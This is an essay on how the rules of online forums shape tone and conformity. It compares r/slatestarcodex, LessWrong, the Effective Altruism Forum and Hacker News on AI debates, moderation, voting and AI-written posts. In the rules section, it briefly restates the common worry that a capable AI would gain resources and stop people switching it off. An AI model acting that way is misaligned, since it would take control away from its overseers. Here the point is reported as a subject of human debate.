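Strict subreddits seem to have more distinctive ways of talking. In *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities*, Koshy, Zhong and colleagues (2026) treat each word a person writes in a subreddit as drawn either from that subreddit's vocabulary or from the vocabulary of other subreddits where the person posted the month before. A subreddit's conformity score is the proportion of words drawn from its own vocabulary. Before the scores were calculated for nine subreddits, two of the researchers sorted them by how much conformity they expected, based partly on the rules. The strict subreddits, which included r/AskHistorians, where answers must be well sourced, averaged 0.85. The middle ones averaged 0.65, and the permissive ones, which included r/pics, averaged 0.40. In most of the nine, long-standing members conformed more than newcomers.

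Narrow topics seem to account for some of the difference. A subreddit for critiques of photographs will be full of photographic terms however lax its moderators are, and ChangeMyView, which has strict rules but covers every subject, scored at the lower end of the strict group. The score measures vocabulary rather than courtesy, and the researchers make no claim about cause.

They also tested whether newcomers and the group change each other. On data from 112 subreddits, a model that mixed the newcomers' vocabulary with the group's predicted unseen comments better than one in which everybody adopts the group's language completely. But nearly all of its lead comes from August 2018. In the other six months the two models were within about 2% of each other, so the group seems to influence its members much more than they influence it.

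Much of what newcomers pick up is not in any written rule. *VALUESCOPE* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that tries to measure these unwritten norms from votes. A language model rewrites a real comment in several versions that keep the content but vary one quality, such as how toxic or supportive it is. A second model, trained on the subreddit's past votes, predicts the vote each version would get. In the researchers' example, changing "ty!" to "thank you" raises the formality score from 0.2 to 0.4 and the predicted vote from 2 to 5. Repeating this over thousands of comments gives a curve showing how much of a quality the members like.

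The researchers applied the method to 13 subreddits about gender, politics, science and finance. Members of all 13 preferred supportive comments to toxic ones, by varying margins. Members of r/askscience strongly favoured serious, supportive comments, while those of its parody, r/shittyaskscience, cared less about support. Because the method keeps the content fixed, it can partly separate a liking for politeness from a liking for the opinions that polite people hold, which a plain count of upvotes can't do. But the votes are predictions from the second model, which correctly picked the higher-scoring of two real comments about 74% of the time.

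ValueScope also examined a split somewhat like the culture war thread's. In 2021 some members of r/wallstreetbets, a rowdy forum about risky investments, founded a calmer one. Afterwards the original forum became less supportive and its members joked more. This may be because the calmer members left, but r/wallstreetbets was also at the centre of the GameStop share craze early that year, which Kumar and colleagues link to a rise in toxic comments across Reddit.

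### Were the founders civil already?

Experiments that display rules at random and comparisons of people before and after they join can't show what habits the founders brought with them. Researchers need comments from before the rules existed, and the blog has some. Its worst toxicity score, about 0.04, dates from 2013, the year before Alexander wrote the comment policy. By this crude measure, his readers were already polite, and the policy can at most have kept them polite or made them slightly more so. He may, however, have been deleting comments informally before then.

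The subreddit began as a place for the same readers, so its founders may also have been civil from the start, but there is no comparable count for it. Comparing how polite new members are there with how polite they were in other subreddits the month before they joined, as Rajadesingan and colleagues did, would show whether the forum attracts polite people or changes how they write. To test whether the written rules cause any change, the moderators would have to display them on a random half of new threads, as r/science did, and follow the same accounts across both halves.

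## Arguments about AI here and on other forums

No known study has measured how people on r/slatestarcodex treat each other when they argue about AI. Of the closest studies, *From Paperclips to Bombs* examines how people on the forum LessWrong describe the dangers of AI, not how politely they do it, and *AI discourse analyzed* covers essays, Twitter, Bluesky and Truth Social but not Reddit. The remaining evidence is a few first-hand accounts and a comparison with three forums where people argue about AI under different rules.

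Of these forums, LessWrong is the most closely related to the subreddit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded it in 2009 for people who wanted to reason better, partly hoping this would help them think about AI. Its lead administrator explains the site's norms in *New User's Guide to LessWrong*. The Effective Altruism Forum is for discussing how to do the most good, and AI risk is one of its main subjects. Lizka Vaintrob, a former staff member, wrote its guide to norms, which others have since revised. Hacker News, owned by the startup investor Y Combinator, is a link-sharing site mostly about technology.

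| | r/slatestarcodex | LessWrong | Effective Altruism Forum | Hacker News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may post | Reddit users | Anyone, but moderators may reject a first post or comment | Anyone, but a first post usually stays off the front page until an administrator checks it | Anyone with an account |
| Rudeness | Slurs, abuse and low-effort trolling (as of 2019) | Partly up to each author, under his or her own posts | Sneering, snark, needless rudeness | Sneering, snark, name-calling, shallow dismissals |
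| Background assumed | None in Alexander's outline of the rules | Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning, with a higher bar for AI | None, if people are clear about their uncertainty | None |
| Voting | One vote, up or down | Votes differ in strength; comments get a separate vote for agreement | Ordinary and strong votes, up or down | Upvotes for all; downvotes on comments after earning enough points |
| Moderation | Volunteers | Site staff, and authors with enough points | "Pretty light", with warnings and bans | Moderators, readers' flags and software |

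The jibe about robot films counts as snark on the Effective Altruism Forum. On Hacker News it is both a sneer and a shallow dismissal. The site's moderator, dang, calls sneering "reliably a marker of bad comments and worse threads". The volunteer moderators of r/slatestarcodex could remove the jibe as low-effort trolling, and on LessWrong such a comment from a newcomer would probably never appear.

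The forums differ more in how they treat a polite question, such as why a company couldn't just switch off a dangerous AI system. Neither Hacker News nor the Effective Altruism Forum has a rule against asking it. LessWrong's moderators have "particularly high standards for new users showing up to talk about AI", and they may reject a post that ignores earlier discussion and suggest something to read. The same newcomer could ask in an open thread, where the standards are much lower.

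Without some such filter, LessWrong's regulars would have to repeat the arguments about an AI's off switch every week. But the filter probably falls harder on sceptics. It applies equally to newcomers who predict doom and those who doubt it, yet people who have read enough of Yudkowsky to know the earlier arguments are more likely than others to have found them convincing. Some sceptics will fail because they haven't done reading that they had no reason to do.

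### Votes and moderators

Members of r/slatestarcodex have only one vote to express both opinions when they think a comment about AI is well argued but wrong. LessWrong lets readers vote on agreement separately, which should help good arguments for unpopular conclusions stay visible. However, LessWrong also gives stronger votes to people whose writing has earned more upvotes. If ten newcomers each add one point to a sceptical comment and three veterans each subtract four, the comment ends at minus two, although most of the voters liked it.

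The Effective Altruism Forum relies on advice, such as Vaintrob's request that people not give a strong upvote merely because they agree with an opinion and want others to see it first. Hacker News users can't downvote direct replies to their own comments, so two people arguing can't simply vote each other down. The site's software also demotes overheated discussions, so an angry thread about human extinction may sink faster than a calm one about chip prices, even if the angry thread contains good arguments.

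LessWrong gives authors unusual power over their critics. Under the scheme announced in *New moderation tools and moderation guidelines*, an author with more than 2,000 points could delete comments on any of their own posts, sometimes without a trace, and ban people from commenting there. The administrator who announced the scheme wanted authors to have these powers anyway, but conceded that Yudkowsky's wish to delete comments was a big consideration. The scheme lets Yudkowsky, who is best known for arguing that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, decide which objections stay under his own posts.

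One user replied that authors would be most likely to be biased when judging their most effective critics. A moderator answered that a banned critic can still write a separate post, which more people will see than a reply deep in a thread. Another moderator shared the worry about losing criticism. The site has since added a public log of deletions and bans, which helps people who suspect a pattern but does little for somebody reading a single post.

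The staff have also banned a persistent critic, Said Achmiz, from the whole site for three years. The head administrator, Oliver Habryka, announced the ban in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025). Habryka had spent around a hundred hours almost every year trying to turn Achmiz into what he considered a good commenter. A response from May 2026, *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*, argues that the ban contradicts LessWrong's own values. Its author concedes that Achmiz isn't especially kind but values him as a check on sloppy thinking: "If I can't explain it to Said Achmiz, I probably don't understand it." The ban wasn't about AI, but it removes an exacting critic from discussions of AI too.

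### What members report

The commenter on Astral Codex Ten who praised the subreddit's good faith in 2025 also found it "relatively agenda-less" and thought it filled a gap that LessWrong had left as it became more focused on AI and as an inner circle of admired writers gained influence. Another commenter called the subreddit a favourite source of new blogs. These are the views of two self-selected commenters, posting under a review by someone who loves Alexander's comment sections. The first also posts essays on the subreddit and usually gets a decent response, which presumably makes their view of it more favourable.

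The claim about LessWrong has better support. A commenter on the newcomers' guide pointed out that the site describes itself as being about rationality, but most of its posts are about AI, even though its default settings favour other subjects. The guide's author agrees that many newcomers arrive because of AI.

Some LessWrong members think the newcomers have made the site worse. One respondent in *How do you feel about LessWrong these days?* says the site made them saner and smarter, but complains that new people are pulling its discussion norms back towards the average. The same respondent had already given up on the Effective Altruism Forum for this reason. If the respondent is right, a subreddit with a lower barrier to entry should have the same problem, unless it attracts fewer people who come only for AI.

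Complaints about r/slatestarcodex mostly concern politics. Members of The Motte, for example, say its moderators favour the left. The subreddit's reputation may still affect who argues about AI there. On a successor to r/SneerClub, a forum that mocks the community, someone who found catastrophic risk from AI plausible wanted people to discuss it with. Another member suggested offshoots of the rationalist forums that had tried to offer the same kind of debate without the racism. People who avoid the subreddit because of racism don't see how its members respond to worries about AI.

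Accounts of a forum's tone are poor evidence. dang believes that people decide Hacker News is nasty after a handful of bad comments, sometimes only one, and that the impression lasts longest when they care deeply about the subject. Both people who build AI and people who fear it care about it in this way. Favourable accounts are biased in the other direction because they come from people who stayed.

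### What the rules could do to the debate

Nobody has measured how any single rule affects arguments about AI, but some effects are easy to predict. A rule requiring charity should make sceptics describe the other side more accurately. People who worry about AI usually argue that a capable system with almost any goal will find it useful to gain resources and to stop people from switching it off, so a sceptic who writes that they expect AI to hate us has misdescribed what most of them believe. A sceptic who has to state the usual argument first will probably then attack one of its steps, for instance by asking whether AI systems have lasting goals, and that gives the other side something to answer. Worried people likewise have to stop treating every sceptic as someone who hasn't noticed how fast AI is improving.

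The Hacker News version of this rule falls between charity and steelmanning. It requires users to reply to "the strongest plausible interpretation of what someone says". It avoids the main problem with steelmanning because it applies only to what the person said.

A rule on evidence like The Motte's should discourage confident forecasts, such as the claim that AI will replace all office workers within two years. But "not much will change" is also a forecast, and it sounds so mild that few people would think to demand evidence for it. People who expect upheaval therefore have to provide more evidence under the rule, regardless of which forecast is better.

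The Effective Altruism Forum handles forecasts differently. Vaintrob encourages predictions even from people who are highly uncertain, as long as they say how sure they are and what the prediction depends on. The forum prefers an imperfectly presented idea to none. This should produce more forecasts, including more bad ones, but readers can check them later. It seems the better rule for AI, where hard evidence often arrives too late to be useful.

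Limits on bare links should reduce the number of news posts. AI companies release models so often that announcements could fill a forum, and having to write even a paragraph about each would discourage people from posting the minor ones. The remaining threads would start with a claim to discuss, but also with the poster's opinion. Hacker News does the reverse of The Motte to avoid giving posters' comments "a privileged position at the top of the page". Its software doesn't let people attach text to a link, so they must add any remarks as an ordinary comment, and they should normally keep the original title.

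Both forums have rules meant to stop posters from slanting a discussion. The Hacker News rule seems fairer for a company's announcement of a new model, which needs no introduction, but a screenshot of one foolish remark by an AI researcher does need one. r/slatestarcodex can't be very strict about links, at least for Alexander's own posts, since automated accounts repost them there.

### What politeness costs

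Under Hacker News's guidelines, comments should become more thoughtful as a topic becomes more divisive, and the Effective Altruism Forum enforces its norms more firmly on sensitive subjects. These policies are sensible for most disputes, but they require people who believe that AI may soon kill everyone to write especially calmly about what seems most urgent to them, and readers may take the calm as a sign that the danger is remote. Courtesy can also make a weak claim look respectable, because a reader who sees six people write long, considerate replies to a poorly supported prediction will reasonably assume that it has some merit.

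One LessWrong member argues that strong criticism inevitably offends, because offence is about status and serious criticism implies that its target deserves less status. This overstates the case, since "your argument skips a step" lowers an author's status much less than "you are a fool". But some accurate criticisms are insulting in any wording, so a moderator who removes everything hurtful will also remove some accurate criticism.

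Rules about tone may also serve the people who run a forum. In *New Hacker News Guideline* (2015), Y Combinator asked users to avoid gratuitous negativity, meaning negativity that adds nothing of substance. It explained that new ideas are fragile and that too much hostility might make someone give up on the next Airbnb. Y Combinator invests in startups, so it has an obvious interest in keeping founders from giving up. The rule permits a respectful argument that a new AI product is dangerous, and Hacker News says it moderates less when the topic is Y Combinator or a company it has funded. Still, Y Combinator justified the rule as a way to protect people who build things, without considering people whom a new product might harm.

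r/slatestarcodex shares readers with other forums, and rules about manners cannot correct for that. LessWrong's guide sends newcomers to a collection of Alexander's essays and to meetups for readers of his blog. Both of his blogs are among the top 30 domains about AI in *AI discourse analyzed*. Some rules have also spread between forums. The Effective Altruism Forum and Hacker News both tell people to change the title "10 Ways To Do X" to "How To Do X", and both make an exception for "The 5 Platonic Solids". When people on r/slatestarcodex, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum agree about AI, some of them will be the same people, and many others will have learned the arguments from the same essays. Hacker News probably draws on a wider public.

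### AI-written posts

Long posts used to take effort to write, so length was a rough sign that the writer cared. The Motte's rule against low-effort posts was based on the assumption that a lazy post would be short. A language model can now write a 1,500-word post in seconds, while reading it takes six minutes at 250 words a minute.

In 2025, The Motte's moderators opened a debate about AI text in *Rule Change Discussion*. They agreed that members should label it and take responsibility for it, but not on how to display it or whether the forum needed a new rule. Several members compared AI text to a bare link or an article copied from someone else's blog, neither of which counts as a contribution. One said that length had always been a bad guide to effort and would now count against a post. Another wanted moderators to judge the content and ignore its source. Opponents answered that the source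 matters, because anyone who types a long bad argument by hand at least wants other people to take it seriously.

Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2025) interviewed 15 moderators of other subreddits in the summer of 2023 for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, and heard similar reasons. All 15 moderated communities that restrict AI-generated content, so the interviews explain the objections but don't measure how common they are. The researchers also searched subreddits' written rules that summer and found rules about AI in 4% of subreddits, but in 20% of the largest 1%.

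Nine of the 15 moderators complained about the quality of AI content, including invented facts and vague prose. Ten said that it defeated the purpose of a community where people come to talk to other people. A moderator of ChangeMyView asked how members could change someone's view when the post expressed only ChatGPT's. Eight had seen malicious uses, such as spam and disguised advertising. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, so the complaints about quality have lost some of their force, but the ChangeMyView moderator's objection would apply even to a perfect essay.

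LessWrong's policy rests on a similar idea. In *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, the moderators argue that readers want to know what the author believes, and that authors asked to defend a sentence may discover they never believed it. Since 2026, LessWrong has required AI text to go in a labelled block that names the model. The rule also covers human text heavily edited by a model and model text edited by a person. Using a model for light editing or research is exempt. Software rejects posts that look too much like unlabelled AI text, even from established members. According to a later version of *New LessWrong Editor!*, the moderators allow first-time users almost no AI text, although people may write in their own language and have a model translate it word for word.

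Some authors objected. Neel Nanda, a researcher who studies the inner workings of AI models, dictates drafts, has a model tidy them up and then edits the result. He feared that he would have to give several popular posts a label that readers would take as a sign to skip them. Moderators replied that those posts were fine and that none had triggered the detector. Another author who dictated drafts was two-thirds of the way through a long series and said the rule would make them very sad. The same author later reread the drafts, found them "basically useless" to other readers, and rewrote almost every sentence by hand.

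The Effective Altruism Forum permits AI text and leaves readers to judge it. Until July 2026, authors had to disclose AI text if it made up more than 10% of a post. Authors who had used no AI said so anyway, while others posted careless AI text under their own names and claimed to have edited it substantially. Now a detector called Pangram labels posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. The moderators set the thresholds so that some posts with a little AI text get no label, and authors can dispute the result.

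Hacker News has the strictest rule of the three, since it forbids even comments that a person wrote and an AI edited. The rule dates from March 11, 2026, according to AIToolly (2026). The site's moderator, dang, had earlier written that generated comments were never allowed, but was reluctant to add this to the guidelines while the technology was changing quickly.

All these policies give people a new way to avoid an argument, which is to accuse its author of using AI. On the Effective Altruism Forum, midtermist12 complained in *midtermist12's quick takes* that the most popular replies to a post written with AI help tried to detect the AI and ignored the ideas. A moderator of a political subreddit told Lloyd and colleagues that members accuse each other of using AI, which is itself uncivil. People writing in a second language may be falsely accused most often, since some detectors have mistaken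 their prose for a machine's. Readers who suspect AI use also find it difficult to be charitable, because they doubt that the author did any thinking.

Labels reduce guessing about who chose the words, but they don't show who did the thinking. One member of the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that somebody can accept a model's mistaken research, rewrite it by hand and post it without a label. Another replied that votes can deal with bad research, but readers can't tell for themselves whose words they are reading.
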